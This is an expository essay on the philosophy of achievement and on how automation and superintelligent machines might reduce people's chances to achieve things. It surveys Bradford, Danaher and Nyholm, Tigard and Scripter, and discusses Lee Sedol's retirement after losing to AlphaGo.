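# Human achievement when machines outperform people at every valued task

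## What an achievement is and why it is thought to make a life better

An achievement is a result that a person brings about competently, by their own activity, through a process that is difficult or requires sacrifice. Reaching the summit of Mount Everest is an achievement for someone who climbs it, but not for someone who is flown there by helicopter. Philosophers who write about achievement often use this example because the two people end up with the same result and differ only in how they got it.

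A machine that designs cars or plans routes better than people do can supply the results, much as a helicopter can take someone to a summit without the climb. In *Automation, work and the achievement gap* (2020), the philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argue that people lose chances for achievement in this way, and they call this loss an "achievement gap". People can lose these chances even if nobody forbids them to try. The extreme case is a superintelligence, an AI system that far exceeds people in every valued intellectual and practical task. How much people would lose to such a system depends on what an achievement is and what, if anything, makes it worth having.

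Philosophers took up both questions late. Von Kriegstein (2016), in *Review of Gwen Bradford*, points out that when Roderick Chisholm summed up Western thinking about intrinsic value in 1968, he listed pleasure, love, knowledge, justice, beauty and several other things, but not achievement. The book under review, Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015), is the most thorough treatment of the subject, and most later writers start from it, including those who reject parts of it.

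### Bradford's account

On Bradford's account, an achievement has the structure of a process that ends in a product. Bradford (2016), in *Featured Philosop-her*, notes that an acorn's growth into an oak has the same structure but is nobody's achievement, so an achievement must involve something more. This further element is not the value of the product. A cure for cancer is valuable and clearly an achievement, but running a record-breaking marathon, as Paula Radcliffe did, and climbing a mountain are achievements too, even though crossing a finish line and being on top of a mountain have no value in themselves.

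Bradford argues that marathons and cures have difficulty in common. By this standard, winning at chess and learning to drive are achievements, while winning the lottery and driving around on an ordinary day are not. How difficult something is depends on the person doing it. Most adults achieve nothing by tying their shoelaces, but Jim, who has one arm and finds it a real challenge, achieves something when he manages it.

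Von Kriegstein reports that Bradford's book explains difficulty entirely in terms of effort. Bradford denies that complexity makes a task difficult in its own right. A conversation in one's native language is easy despite being very complex, and holding a heavy rock overhead for a couple of minutes is hard even though it isn't complex. She thinks complex tasks tend to be difficult only because they tend to take effort. She also counts only effort above a certain intensity, so a very long stretch of mild exertion cannot be more difficult than an hour of intense exertion, and she sets the threshold lower for board games than for marathons. Von Kriegstein finds the varying threshold odd because any activity belongs to many kinds at once, so whether it is an achievement will depend on how the assessor chooses to classify it.

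He has a more serious objection to making difficulty wholly relative to the agent. If effort is all that counts, Michael Phelps's Olympic gold may have been no more of an achievement for Phelps than swimming a mile within an hour is for a third-grader. That view is partly right but incomplete. Von Kriegstein (2017), in *Effort and Achievement*, leans towards the view that the size of an achievement depends on both agent-relative and agent-neutral factors. Hirji (2018), in *Not Always Worth the Effort*, describes his proposal for the agent-neutral part: an activity is difficult if an adult of average capabilities would be likely to fail at it.

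Difficulty alone does not make something an achievement, because someone can labour for years at a hopelessly confused project and succeed only by luck. Bradford's remaining condition is therefore competent causation, which means that the person brings about the product through skill or understanding rather than luck. The process need not be reliable, though. Developing penicillin involved a good deal of luck, and the winner of a race against many very skilled runners might easily have lost, but developing the drug and winning the race are both achievements. In her book, Bradford defines competence as having enough justified true beliefs about how one's actions cause the product, and building robots requires more of them than tying shoes. Karlan, in *Human Achievement and Artificial Intelligence*, instead explains competence by the agent's capacities and dispositions. The two accounts agree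 about easy cases, such as the person who unwittingly stumbles on a cure for cancer and so lacks competence. The competence must also cause the product. If one gust of wind blows a skilled archer's arrow off course and another blows it back, the archer has shot well, but that is not why the arrow hit the target.

The helicopter passenger fails on two counts, because the trip took almost no effort and the pilot's skill produced the result. Landing a helicopter on Everest may well be an achievement for the pilot.

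### Four factors instead of three conditions

Danaher and Nyholm build on Bradford's account by combining it with work on praiseworthiness by Hannah Maslen, Julian Savulescu and Carin Hunt. They think of achievement as the positive side of responsibility. Just as people can deserve blame for bad outcomes, they can deserve credit for good ones. Danaher and Nyholm use four factors to assess how much of an achievement something is.

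- **The value of the output.** The more valuable the result, the greater the achievement, other things being equal. A neutral result can still qualify. Lee Sedol's eighteen world titles in the board game Go made the world neither better nor worse, in their view, but winning them showed excellences that deserve praise.
- **The causal contribution.** The agent must play a significant and sufficiently non-lucky part in producing the output. Bill Gates had plenty of luck, but he did far more to bring about his wealth than a lottery winner does.
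- **Costly commitment.** The more effort, time, attention and stress the agent puts in, the greater the achievement, typically.
- **Voluntariness.** An achievement may count for less if someone forced the agent into it, though an amateur who completes a marathon at gunpoint has still done something considerable.

Something counts as an achievement for Bradford only if it meets all of her conditions. Danaher and Nyholm favour an overall judgement, in which strength on one factor can make up for weakness on another. They include the value of the output in that judgement and consider only results that are good or neutral, whereas Bradford accepts that an art heist can be an achievement.

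The disagreement that matters most for automation is about effort. Bradford holds that something easy for a person is not an achievement for that person. Danaher and Nyholm disagree. If Mozart could compose an opera with less effort than a lesser composer needed, his opera need not be any less of an achievement. An amateur may have to fight harder than a professional to finish a marathon, but the professional has spent years training and given up time with family. Danaher and Nyholm treat effort on the day as only one kind of cost. In their view, cost must not be arbitrary, and it is relevant to an achievement but not necessary for it.

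Hirji makes the same point with a violin virtuoso who plays a Paganini caprice flawlessly and without strain. Bradford replies that the performance is an achievement relative to talented violinists in general, but not for him. She could add that his real achievement lies in the years of practice. Hirji then supposes that, after months of preparing the piece, the violinist injures his wrist and never performs it. He has practised just as much, yet he seems to have achieved less than if he had played. Von Kriegstein thinks that people who admire effortless success are really admiring ability, but that does not seem to explain why the injured violinist achieved less, since he had developed his ability just as far.

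So the virtuoso's performance is an achievement even though it is easy. This is a problem for a theory that considers only effort in the moment. It is less of a problem for the view that an achievement must take work, training or attention at some point, because the virtuoso trained beforehand. An opera that took none of these from its composer would be a counterexample to that view too, but it is hard to find a clear case. It is reasonable, then, to require that an achievement either be difficult or take work, training or attention. The choice of requirement matters because a machine that makes a task easy destroys the achievement at once if present effort is essential, but may leave much of it intact if long-developed skill can take the place of struggle.

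### Why an achievement might be worth having

People spend much of their lives avoiding difficulty, so it is strange that it should be central to anything good. Bradford explains this with a form of perfectionism, the philosophical view, with roots in Aristotle, that exercising and developing characteristically human capacities is good in itself. All perfectionists count reason among these capacities, and Bradford adds the will. Difficult activity exercises the will, and competently causing a result exercises reason. An achievement does both in a single process, and she thinks this unity has some further value of its own.

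Bradford's main evidence is a comparison of two novelists, Smith and Jones, who write equally good books. Smith has the usual ups and downs, while Jones loses his wife, his house and his dog, struggles with his mental health and finds the writing agonizing. She judges that Jones's book is the better achievement, and concludes that difficulty must add the value, since the cases differ only in difficulty.

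Hirji answers with a pair of poets, adapted from Virginia Woolf. William and Judith are equally gifted siblings in Elizabethan England. William goes to school and then to London, and writes classics. Judith's family keeps her at her chores and marries her off against her will, and the sonnets she scribbles on scraps of paper are middling. If effort gives an achievement its essential value (the value it has simply as an achievement), then Judith's obstacles make hers more valuable, and she would have achieved less of that value if she had lived an easier life and written much better poems. Bradford can reply that William's work is greater in other respects, and that writing anything at all in Judith's position shows remarkable determination. Both points are true, but they leave out that Judith lost the chance to use her talent fully. Hirji separates the difficulty of writing itself from the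 difficulty of getting to write at all, and counts only overcoming the first as a creative achievement. Her distinction also weakens the case of the two novelists, since much of what Jones goes through has nothing to do with writing novels.

Hirji remains a perfectionist but wants a longer list of capacities, including creative and musical ones. She counts as an achievement anything that competently tests the limit of one of them. Some of these capacities are fully expressed only in a good product, so the product has a role that Bradford denies it. This seems the better version of the theory, and it makes achievement easier to lose. It implies that a gifted diagnostician with no one to diagnose has lost the use of a particular talent, which mountaineering will not replace. If the value of achievement came mostly from exercising the will, people who lost their professions to machines could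 recover most of what they had lost by doing something else equally hard.

Like perfectionism, objective list theories can give achievement a place in a good life. They name several things that are good for people. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, includes achievement alongside loving relationships, meaningful knowledge, autonomy and pleasure, and holds that such goods benefit people whatever their attitudes to them. *The Elements of Well-Being* explains that, on this kind of theory, a life full of pleasure could still be of low quality if it lacked the other items. Some psychologists have arrived at similar lists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being*, Martin Seligman, a leader of positive psychology, has suggested that his field should study accomplishment together with positive emotion, engagement, relationships and meaning.

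A list of what is good for people doesn't explain why each item is on it. *Hedonism Reconsidered* (Crisp 2003) separates the question of what is good for people from the question of what makes it good for them. Three people may all list accomplishment, one because it perfects human nature, one because people desire it, and one because being an accomplishment is enough to make something good. They agree for now, but if people stopped wanting to accomplish things, the second person would have to remove it from the list.

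A third explanation is that achievement gives a life meaning. Danaher and Nyholm follow Susan Wolf, for whom a life is meaningful when a person is passionately engaged in projects that also have value from a wider point of view. They cite Einstein's theories as an example of how achievements give a life meaning, and they hold that a life without achievement is impoverished by comparison. *Giving Your Life Meaning*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, links meaning and achievement more closely: a life gains meaning to the extent that the person freely and competently achieves the aims they devote it to. On this view, devotion to aims the person fails to achieve gives a life purpose but no meaning. Difficulty is not part of the account, so a tool that made the work easier would not reduce the life's meaning as long as the person still achieved the aim competently. A machine would reduce it by reaching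 the aim first.

These theories do not all give achievement the same kind of value. Something can be good in itself, making the world better without being good for anyone. G. E. Moore thought that a beautiful world nobody ever saw would be good in this way. Other things, such as the end of a headache, are good for a particular person. Karlan observes that Bradford and those who respond to her take achievements to have value whether or not they make the achiever better off. For example, a composer who ruins her health and friendships to finish a great symphony may have added something valuable to the world while making her own life worse.

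This affects what could make up for a loss of achievement. If all that matters is that the world contains great achievements, a few brilliant people working on the few problems left to humans might be enough. But if achievement matters because each person's life goes better with some of it, their success does nothing for everyone else.

### The sceptical alternative

Perhaps achievement has no value of its own. Keller (2004), in *Welfare and the Achievement of Goals*, describes the Instrumental View, on which reaching a goal benefits someone only if what they aimed at would have been good for them anyway. A hedonist, who thinks only pleasure is good for people, would accept this view. Achieving a happy life benefits you because a happy life is pleasant, but achieving a goal of eating gravel doesn't benefit you.

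A hedonist can answer the helicopter case by saying that the climber is better off because the climb was absorbing and the memory of it will last. To rule out that answer, suppose that the passenger slept through the flight and wakes on the summit with a false but perfectly convincing memory of having climbed. The two now enjoy the same satisfaction. The hedonist can grant that only the climber has achieved anything, but denies that this makes any difference to how well their lives are going. To reject the hedonist's view, one must also judge that the deceived passenger is missing something worth having. Many people do judge this, and Rice relies on people's considered judgements in defending his list. That judgement is respectable evidence, but there is little other evidence for someone who does not share it.

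If hedonists are right, the loss of achievement to machines matters only insofar as it affects how much people enjoy their lives. People who love their work would lose a pleasure when a machine took it over, but an equal pleasure would fully compensate them, even if it came from a false memory.

On a desire theory, by contrast, achievement matters for as long as people want it. Someone who wants to have climbed a mountain does not get what they want by taking a helicopter to the summit, still less by falsely believing that they climbed it. But if machines deprived people of achievements they wanted, ceasing to want them would remove the loss as effectively as finding new things to achieve. For anyone who thinks that achievements matter only for their useful results, machines that produce better results are simply an improvement, and climbing to a summit one could reach by air is wasted effort.

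All these sceptics can still worry about boredom, frustration and loss of status among people with nothing useful to do. But they cannot regret the loss of achievement for its own sake, or cite that loss as a reason for a superintelligence to leave anything undone. Most of what philosophers say about achievement gaps therefore depends on rejecting these sceptics' views.

### Replaced or outperformed

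One way machines can prevent people from achieving things is by replacing them, so that a machine does a task a person used to do. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish total replacement, in which a machine takes over every task in a job, from collaborative displacement, in which it takes over some tasks and the worker continues to do the rest. When a robot takes over all of a welder's work, the welder no longer carries out a process or makes a product, so there is nothing to assess for difficulty or competence.

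Being outperformed is different because the person still does the task, even though the machine can do it better. Lee Sedol lost a five-game match to the program AlphaGo by four games to one in March 2016. He retired in November 2019, saying that he could no longer be at the top even if he became the number one. But he could still play, and another title match would have been as hard for him as ever and taken the same mastery to win. Karlan compares the fastest human sprinter, whose achievement is not diminished because a fighter jet is faster. Bradford's conditions lead to the same conclusion, since the effort a game takes from Lee does not depend on what AlphaGo can do. Von Kriegstein's agent-neutral standard does not support the pessimist either, because it measures difficulty against an average adult and not against the best player of any kind.

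Even when a better machine doesn't replace any part of a person's activity, it may change the point of it. Suppose a helicopter with an empty seat is waiting at the foot of a mountain. A climber who wants to climb can ignore it. But if she is carrying medicine to people stranded near the top, and the helicopter will deliver the same medicine hours before she arrives, her climb is redundant effort, meaning effort towards a result that would have come about as well or better without it. This is so even though the climb is just as hard and skilful as it would have been without the helicopter. Bradford mentions people who bake their own bread when better bread is easy to get, and they seem to find it worthwhile. It is much less obvious whether the same holds for someone who set out to save lives, and whether what she does still counts as an achievement at all.

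The pilot also has a decision to make, because if he cares about the climber's achievement, he could withhold his help. That would be monstrous if people were waiting for medicine. If only the summit were at stake, it might be a kindness, or it might be an imposition on a climber who would have been glad of the lift. A superintelligence would be in the pilot's position with respect to nearly everything people try to do, which raises the question of whether it should ever withhold its help.

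## How automation removes chances for achievement without coercion

Danaher and Nyholm write about paid work and machines far more limited than a superintelligence. Paid work takes up much of most people's lives and often shapes their sense of who they are. They argue that achievement is an important part of what makes work meaningful, and that automation tends to lower three of the four factors they use to assess achievement: the value of the output, the worker's causal contribution to it, and how much the worker gives up to produce it. Automation therefore tends to leave people with fewer or smaller achievements, even if they keep their jobs.

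A job can be seen as a bundle of tasks that contribute to a larger product. In a computer company, one group designs the computer, another makes the chips, another makes the casing and another sells the result. Each group has its own output, which may be worth much more or much less than the finished computer. A legal secretary who only staples papers together may work for a firm that does a great deal of good and still achieve very little. So a machine can improve a company's product while leaving its workers with less to be proud of.

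### Replacing workers and working alongside them

Total replacement is the simplest case, since a welder whose whole job has gone to a robot has no part in the cars it makes. Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther add that he also loses a rational basis for aiming at the result, which they call a striving gap. Danaher and Nyholm discuss replacement only briefly because it is so clear. The welder's exclusion follows directly from the robot's purpose, because a factory buys it so that people will not have to do the welding. If it works as intended, the welders no longer contribute to the cars.

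The cases are harder when workers stay on and share the work with a machine. Danaher and Nyholm describe three such arrangements, in which people supervise the machine, maintain it or follow its instructions.

Supervising machines does the least damage to achievement. If engineers design a car in detail and robots build it, the creative work is still the engineers' and the finished car reflects their skill. Danaher and Nyholm worry that only a small elite will get such jobs, which would limit how many people have chances for achievement but not what each supervisor achieves. They also worry that even supervisors deserve less credit when machines learn for themselves. AlphaGo's designers, for example, did not work out its strategies or write them into the program, and some of its moves surprised them. They made less of a causal contribution to those moves, and put less work into them, than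 a Go master who played them would have.

That seems right about the moves. But the designers also built a program that could beat Lee Sedol, which was difficult, took great skill and is a clear achievement. Similarly, a football coach can achieve something without scoring the goals. Supervising a learning machine seems to change the supervisor's achievement more than it diminishes it, at least while building the machine remains hard. Someone who merely types in a request for a car and approves the resulting design has a much weaker claim to an achievement.

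Danaher and Nyholm compare the workers who maintain the machines to a touring musician's road crew, whose work makes the concert possible but is worth less than the music. Moving into maintenance mainly lowers the value of the worker's own output and makes their causal contribution less direct. It need not reduce the effort required, since repairing an industrial robot may be harder than welding. How much the value falls is also debatable. If the concert cannot go ahead without the sound engineer, her contribution may not be worth so much less than the singer's, and Danaher and Nyholm later concede that their remarks about support crews were dismissive. Maintenance work is a loss only for someone who would otherwise have had the better role. A fine welder who now services welding robots has lost something, but someone who would otherwise have had no part in making cars may have gained.

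People may also follow a machine's orders instead of supervising it. For example, an algorithm designs a fuel-efficient car and people build it, or an algorithm plans a route through a warehouse and a worker walks it. By Danaher and Nyholm's reasoning, this reduces all three vulnerable factors. The worker's output is less valuable because it involves no independence or creativity. The worker's causal contribution shrinks to carrying out the algorithm's decisions. The commitment also demands less of the worker, since an Uber driver, unlike a traditional taxi driver, does not have to look for passengers or work out how to get them home.

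Drivers might object that they now work harder, driving longer hours to earn a decent wage and putting more effort into pleasing passengers who will rate them. Danaher and Nyholm reply that this extra effort may be arbitrary and so not count towards achievement, since long hours caused by low pay are a sign that the job has got worse. Bradford could resist this, because on her account effort makes something difficult whatever the reason for it. Danaher and Nyholm's stronger reply is that even if the extra effort is not arbitrary, it goes into a less valuable output, so a warehouse worker may run around all day and still achieve less than someone with a more valuable task.

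Voluntariness is the one condition for achievement that automation doesn't clearly undermine. A route-planning algorithm doesn't force anyone to take the job, and Danaher and Nyholm find it hard to see how automation could make work involuntary unless machines became people's slave masters. Most people already work because they need the money. Automation may leave them with fewer jobs to choose from, but Danaher and Nyholm don't think this matters much, since people can achieve things even when they have no choice about trying.

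### Loss without force

Without coercion, people lose chances for achievement through many separate decisions, each of which makes sense to the person making it and none of which is meant to reduce achievement. Suppose a company sells toasters in twelve countries and employs translators who are good at writing the manuals and proud of their work. Then a program becomes available that produces equally clear manuals in minutes for almost nothing. The company adopts it to stay in business, because a rival already has and can charge less. Customers buy the cheaper toaster without thinking about the manual. A translator who refuses to use the program finishes one manual while her colleague finishes forty, so she starts using it too. Before long she only checks the program's work, and eventually the company finds that it doesn't need checking.

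The translator is still free to translate toaster manuals at home, but she has lost other people's need for her translations, along with the readers, colleagues and salary that came with it. Even a well-protected legal right to try would not give these back, because her chance to achieve something for others depended on their needing a person to do it, and now a program can. Restoring exactly what she had would require stopping the company from using the program, or paying it not to. Any force used would fall on the company and its customers.

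These decisions can be criticized even though nobody is forced. Smids, Berkers and colleagues (2024), in *Employers have a duty of beneficence to design for meaningful work*, use logistics warehouses as a case study to argue that employers ought to do good to their workers by designing for meaningful work. Such a duty carries some weight when the same software could run a warehouse in several ways, some of which leave more to the workers. It may well require an employer to accept slightly slower deliveries for the sake of better jobs. It is much harder to argue that an employer must keep paying people for what a machine does far better at a hundredth of the cost, especially if doing so would bankrupt the firm and destroy the jobs anyway.

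### Four remedies and their weaknesses

Danaher and Nyholm suggest four responses to achievement gaps and find a weakness in each. The first is for employers to emphasize the other goods that work offers, such as good colleagues, mastery of a skill and freedom to decide how to do one's tasks. But good morale and freedom do little to make up for a job that consists of stapling papers together all day. Automation may also erode these goods, because it leaves workers with fewer colleagues, and managers may watch the remaining workers more closely to make sure they work safely with the machines.

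People could also add handmade details to things that machines mostly make. Machines in a furniture factory could produce the tables and chairs, and workers could then carve them as they liked. A company called Sticks already attracts customers with the hand-drawn artwork on every piece of its furniture. But a business cannot invent tasks just to keep its workers fulfilled, so the carvers will have jobs only as long as enough customers want the carvings.

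People could also come to see achievement as belonging to teams. Many great achievements were collective, and a team's product can suffer if any one member does badly. Danaher and Nyholm admit that this reframes the problem more than it solves it. It will not convince workers whose tasks have become marginal, so it works only if each person's part seems essential to the whole. That is difficult to arrange when the machines are meant to reduce the team's need for people.

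Danaher and Nyholm think the ultimate solution may be to look for achievement outside work. People with less work to do would have more time for sport, art, hobbies and family projects. They would also choose these activities freely, whereas many people have little choice about their work. But Danaher and Nyholm concede that their argument applies outside the workplace too, so machines that take over parts of these activities may create further achievement gaps. This concession matters more than the others because it extends the argument to everything people do, and so to a superintelligence.

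### Achievement gaps and responsibility gaps

Danaher and Nyholm present achievement gaps as the mirror image of responsibility gaps. A responsibility gap arises when a machine does harm that somebody ought to answer for, but nobody foresaw or controlled its behavior well enough to deserve the blame. The philosopher Daniel Tigard accepts most of what they say about automation but denies that an achievement gap has this structure.

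Tigard argues that an achievement gap would mirror a responsibility gap only if praise for an achievement were fitting but there were nobody whom it was fitting to praise. Total replacement leaves nobody to praise, but it creates no such gap, because what a machine produces by itself is not an achievement and so there is nothing to praise anyone for. A mechanic who repairs the machine and gets production going again may deserve praise, but then the mechanic can receive it. Supervisors and people who follow a machine's orders can likewise receive any praise they deserve.

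Tigard argues that wanting to praise someone doesn't make praise fitting, though people may be disappointed to find nobody to praise. He gives the example of a birthday greeting from a long-lost friend that turns out to be an automatic message from the friend's digital calendar. Gratitude seemed fitting at first but no longer does, so the recipient isn't left owing thanks with nobody to thank.

Tigard is right that responsibility gaps differ from achievement gaps, and they hurt different people. A responsibility gap hurts someone who seeks an apology or compensation and finds nobody who owes it, while an achievement gap hurts the worker who misses out. Tigard suggests that the worker cannot really suffer this kind of harm, because he has done nothing praiseworthy and so is due no praise. But the worker can be harmed by losing the chance to do something praiseworthy, just as a runner may reasonably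 mind losing the chance to win a medal when organisers cancel a race. Tigard himself accepts that automation can take away people's chances to achieve things. For this reason Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, treats the dispute about responsibility as beside the point.

### Achievement spread and achievement swaps

Scripter distinguishes the weak version of the achievement gap thesis, that automation removes some chances for achievement, from the strong version, that fewer chances remain overall. Danaher and Nyholm do not say which version they mean, though some of their remarks about society at large suggest the strong one. Their argument supports the weak version, but the strong version needs the further premise that automation eliminates more jobs and tasks in which people can achieve things than it creates. Economists have not settled a parallel dispute about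 whether machines mostly substitute for human labour or complement it.

Scripter's main example of how automation can add to achievement comes from medicine. In 2018 the scientist and investor Kai-Fu Lee described a diagnostic app, available in China, that draws on more than 400 million publications and makes recommendations that doctors are free to reject. Something is lost when a doctor leaves it to the app to tell a cancerous growth from a harmless one, because the doctor no longer uses a difficult skill closely connected to something valuable. But the app may also enable a country doctor to save patients who would otherwise have died. Scripter calls this effect achievement spread. A machine takes over a subordinate task, so more people, including less skilled ones, do better at the larger aim that the task serves. The larger aim must itself be something that people can achieve.

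An achievement swap occurs when a machine takes over a task and frees people to spend time on others that offer their own achievements. A doctor who spends less time on diagnosis can spend more on surgery, on teaching patients about their treatment and on comforting them. The economist Steven McMullen told Scripter that statistical work thirty or forty years ago involved a lot of difficult calculation and programming. Software now does most of this, and economists use the time to think harder about their models, which is also difficult but much more enjoyable. Less specialised jobs can change in the same way. After cash machines began dispensing money, bank tellers could spend more time advising customers.

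The evidence for these gains is thin. It consists of one economist's account of his own field and a plausible guess that advising people is more challenging and worthwhile than counting out banknotes. Still, Scripter needs only to show that such gains are possible and that anyone defending the strong thesis has to take them into account. He does not claim that the gains outweigh the losses, and he regards whether they do as an empirical question.

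One objection to achievement spread is that the app may spread good results without spreading achievement. Scripter imagines a woman who can cure any illness by touch. She does enormous good, but it takes her so little effort that her cures hardly count as achievements. A company then studies her and develops a technology that lets anybody do the same. These Techno-Healers bring health to everyone, but healing is no longer an achievement.

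Scripter accepts this verdict on the Techno-Healers but denies that diagnostic tools will make medicine like theirs in the near or middle term. Diagnosis is valuable mainly because it helps doctors heal people, and nobody would celebrate a doctor who was brilliant at identifying rare cancers but whose patients all died soon afterwards. Diagnosis is also only one of a doctor's tasks, and the others remain hard. Finally, healing is not a competition, so saving lives is no less of an achievement for a physician in rural West Virginia or for specialists in Boston if both can now diagnose cancer equally well.

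This reply depends mostly on the basket of tasks, because the doctor shares in the achievement only as long as the doctor has something difficult left to contribute. If a patient survives who would otherwise have died, the result is better, and Danaher and Nyholm count that in an achievement's favour, but it doesn't show whose achievement it is. If the app finds a tumour and the doctor removes it, the doctor deserves credit because removing it took skill. If the doctor only read the app's advice aloud and the patient recovered by following it, the result would be just as good, but the doctor would have achieved next to nothing.

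### Following orders as a loss of autonomy

Scripter agrees that warehouse workers who follow a scanner's instructions lose something, but he thinks Danaher and Nyholm misdescribe the loss, because choosing one's own path between the shelves was never much of an achievement. On Bradford's account, working with the scanner may even offer achievements, because moving so many items so quickly is hard and takes some competence. Some warehouses also hold "power hours" that turn the work into a kind of contest.

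The scanner does take away control. It directs workers where to go and lets managers track their pace and threaten to dismiss those who fall behind. Scripter calls this an autonomy gap, which occurs when a technology reduces someone's control over some of their activities or subjects those activities to new surveillance backed by sanctions. He relies on two studies of Amazon's warehouses. In one, a worker said that there was no need to think and that eight hours could feel like twenty-four. In the other, workers who feared losing their jobs almost always mentioned the system that measured their productivity. How managers describe the problem matters because a manager who thinks workers lack a sense of achievement may offer prizes to the fastest, which does nothing about the surveillance.

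This argument is persuasive about warehouses, but less so about following orders in general. A taxi driver who has spent years learning a city's streets loses the use of that skill when software chooses the route. A car designer who now assembles what an algorithm has designed also loses the use of a skill. Scripter acknowledges that autonomy gaps and achievement gaps can occur together, and these look like cases of both.

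Autonomy gaps also complicate the claim that automation mostly does not affect voluntariness. Danaher and Nyholm consider whether people take on their work willingly. But someone can willingly take a warehouse job and then have no say in where or how fast she walks, and face dismissal if she doesn't comply. That control over how she does the job is close to coercion.

### Losses that gains elsewhere cannot offset

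The strong thesis is about the total number of chances for achievement, which doesn't show who has them. In *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?*, Scripter (2026) discusses a version of this problem that concerns meaning in general, not only achievement. His opponents hold that people who lose their work to machines can find meaning elsewhere, perhaps in something better. For instance, Susskind (2023), in *Work and meaning in the age of AI*, regards the link between work and meaning as contingent. People may find meaning in work because they spend most of their time on it, and in a world with less work they may find it in whatever they do instead.

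Scripter grants this but thinks it doesn't help people who live through the change. They live in societies where a job brings income, standing and a structure to the week, so losing it damages other parts of their lives too. They have also built their lives around particular kinds of work. He draws on Bernard Williams's idea of a ground project, an undertaking so central to someone's life that it helps give them a reason to go on living. Such projects take years to form, and people can't replace them at will. So even if other worthwhile activities are available, a given person may not be able to find meaning in them. Scripter calls this the accessibility problem.

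Scripter gives the example of self-driving lorries that replace long-distance drivers almost overnight. A driver for whom life on the road is part of who he is may find that he lacks the training for other pursuits or doesn't care about them. Scripter considers such a loss so hard to absorb because it is both a "meaning whack", the sudden loss of a source of meaning, and a "meaning wipe", the loss of a whole kind of source. A driver who loses one job can look for another like it, unless nobody employs drivers any more.

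This is compatible with what he says about spread and swaps. Suppose automation puts a thousand middle-aged drivers out of work and creates equally good chances for achievement for a thousand young engineers. The total hasn't fallen, so this doesn't support the strong thesis, but it doesn't compensate the drivers either. A swap within a single job can fail for the same reason. If a doctor went into medicine because she loved difficult diagnoses, and has always found patients hard to talk to, she won't feel that more time with them replaces what she lost.

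The argument applies only to what Scripter calls a transitional era, in which machines are rapidly taking over jobs but society still revolves around work. Even then, some people will adapt easily, and later generations who have never known work may have nothing to grieve for. Scripter is sympathetic to proposals to slow the development and adoption of AI, and his argument supports them because slower change would give people time to form new projects.

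### A doctor with five tasks

How far could spread and swaps make up for achievement gaps? Suppose a doctor works fifty hours a week, split equally among diagnosing patients, choosing their treatment, operating, explaining how to recover and comforting them. Machines take over these tasks one at a time, in that order, and each time she divides the hours she saves equally among the remaining tasks. Once machines have taken over *k* tasks, she has 50/(5 − *k*) hours a week for each remaining one.

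| Latest task to go | Tasks she still does | Hours for each |
|---|---|---|
| None | All five | 10 |
| Diagnosing | Choosing treatment, operating, explaining, comforting | 12.5 |
| Choosing treatment | Operating, explaining, comforting | 16.7 |
| Operating | Explaining, comforting | 25 |
| Explaining | Comforting | 50 |
| Comforting | None | No task left |

When machines take over diagnosis, things can turn out as Scripter describes. The doctor loses one kind of achievement but has more time for others, and less expert colleagues save patients they would previously have lost. When machines also choose the treatment, she carries out plans she did not make, like workers who build a car to an algorithm's design. But surgery is difficult, and she is still partly responsible for each cure.

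Achievement spread largely ends when the machine takes over surgery. Spread requires people to achieve the larger aim, healing patients, and the machine now does most of that. Patients recover as well as ever, but the doctor contributes little, except perhaps with those who would neglect their recovery if she didn't explain it well. Swaps can continue longer because they need only another worthwhile task for her to turn to. With fifty hours a week to comfort people, the doctor may become extraordinarily good at it. Comforting frightened people well is hard and takes understanding, so it can certainly be an achievement.

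But she may not have fifty hours of comforting to do. McMullen said that economists could put all the time they saved into better work because there was so much room for improvement, but medicine may be different. If each doctor's patients want only the ten hours of comfort a week they always had, a clinic with five doctors now needs only one. Chances for achievement at that clinic have fallen overall, even though there is still a task that only people do. When the machine takes over comforting too, the last doctor has no task left in medicine to fill her free hours.

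Economists have become more cautious about claims that a particular task will always be safe from automation, such as Lee's claim that no machine can comfort patients. According to Susskind, they increasingly recognise that machines are becoming more capable in directions that are hard to predict. In many newer economic models, which tasks can be automated is a result of the model rather than an assumption fixed in advance.

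New tasks may also appear as machines take over old ones, so that the doctor can move on to a sixth task and then a seventh. This helps only if there is a reason to have people do the new tasks. Since a superintelligence by definition does every valued task better, the reason would have to be something other than skill. One possibility is that machines are scarce. If there are too few, it makes sense to have them perform surgery and leave comforting to the doctor, even if they would be better at that too, so her patients still need her. Economists call this comparative advantage, and a lawyer who types faster than her secretary relies on it when she leaves the typing to him. Scarcity becomes a weaker reason as machines become cheaper and more plentiful. Patients may also want a person at the bedside simply because it is a person, and then a better machine would not be a substitute.

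Suppose, though, that no such reason is left in medicine or any other occupation. Tigard's reply still holds, because nobody in a fully automated hospital goes without praise they deserve, but Tigard never denied that people lose chances to achieve things. Spread and swaps no longer occur in paid work, so the strong thesis is now true there. Scripter's position is consistent with this, since Scripter conceded the case of the Techno-Healers and defended spread only for the near and middle term. Autonomy gaps in warehouse work disappear along with the jobs, though people without jobs could still lose control over their lives in other ways. Scripter's later argument holds for people who built their lives around work, but it doesn't extend to those who grow up after work has gone.

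Most of Danaher and Nyholm's own remedies also fail. Raising morale, carving furniture by hand and working in teams are ways to improve jobs, and there are no jobs left to improve. The remaining remedy is to seek achievement outside work. The doctor can't heal patients whom a machine has already healed, but she can take up the cello or learn to play chess, and no employer can replace her at either. A machine will still be better at both, so this remedy works only if playing well is still an achievement for her.

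## What is lost when people are outperformed but not replaced

Lee Sedol kept playing Go professionally for more than three years after DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat him in March 2016. When he retired and gave AI as a reason, he became the standard example for philosophers who ask what people lose when a machine outperforms them at a task they can still do.

### Why Lee Sedol retired

Dean (2026) recalls in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* that Lee's defeat shocked people partly because many saw Go as uniquely human. In the second game, AlphaGo played a move that its engineers thought a human would choose about one time in 10,000. Lee had assumed that the program merely calculated probabilities, but this move persuaded him that AlphaGo was creative. He took more than twelve minutes to reply and lost the game.

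When Lee retired in 2019, he spoke to the Yonhap news agency about no longer being at the top (CNN, 2019), but he had other reasons for leaving. According to Futurism, he had already left the Korean professional league over how it handled money, and his nationality kept him out of the leagues in China and Japan. His retirement is therefore weak evidence that losing to a machine is enough to make a champion quit. Karlan accepts this but thinks the worry deserves an answer whatever made Lee leave, because so many people share it.

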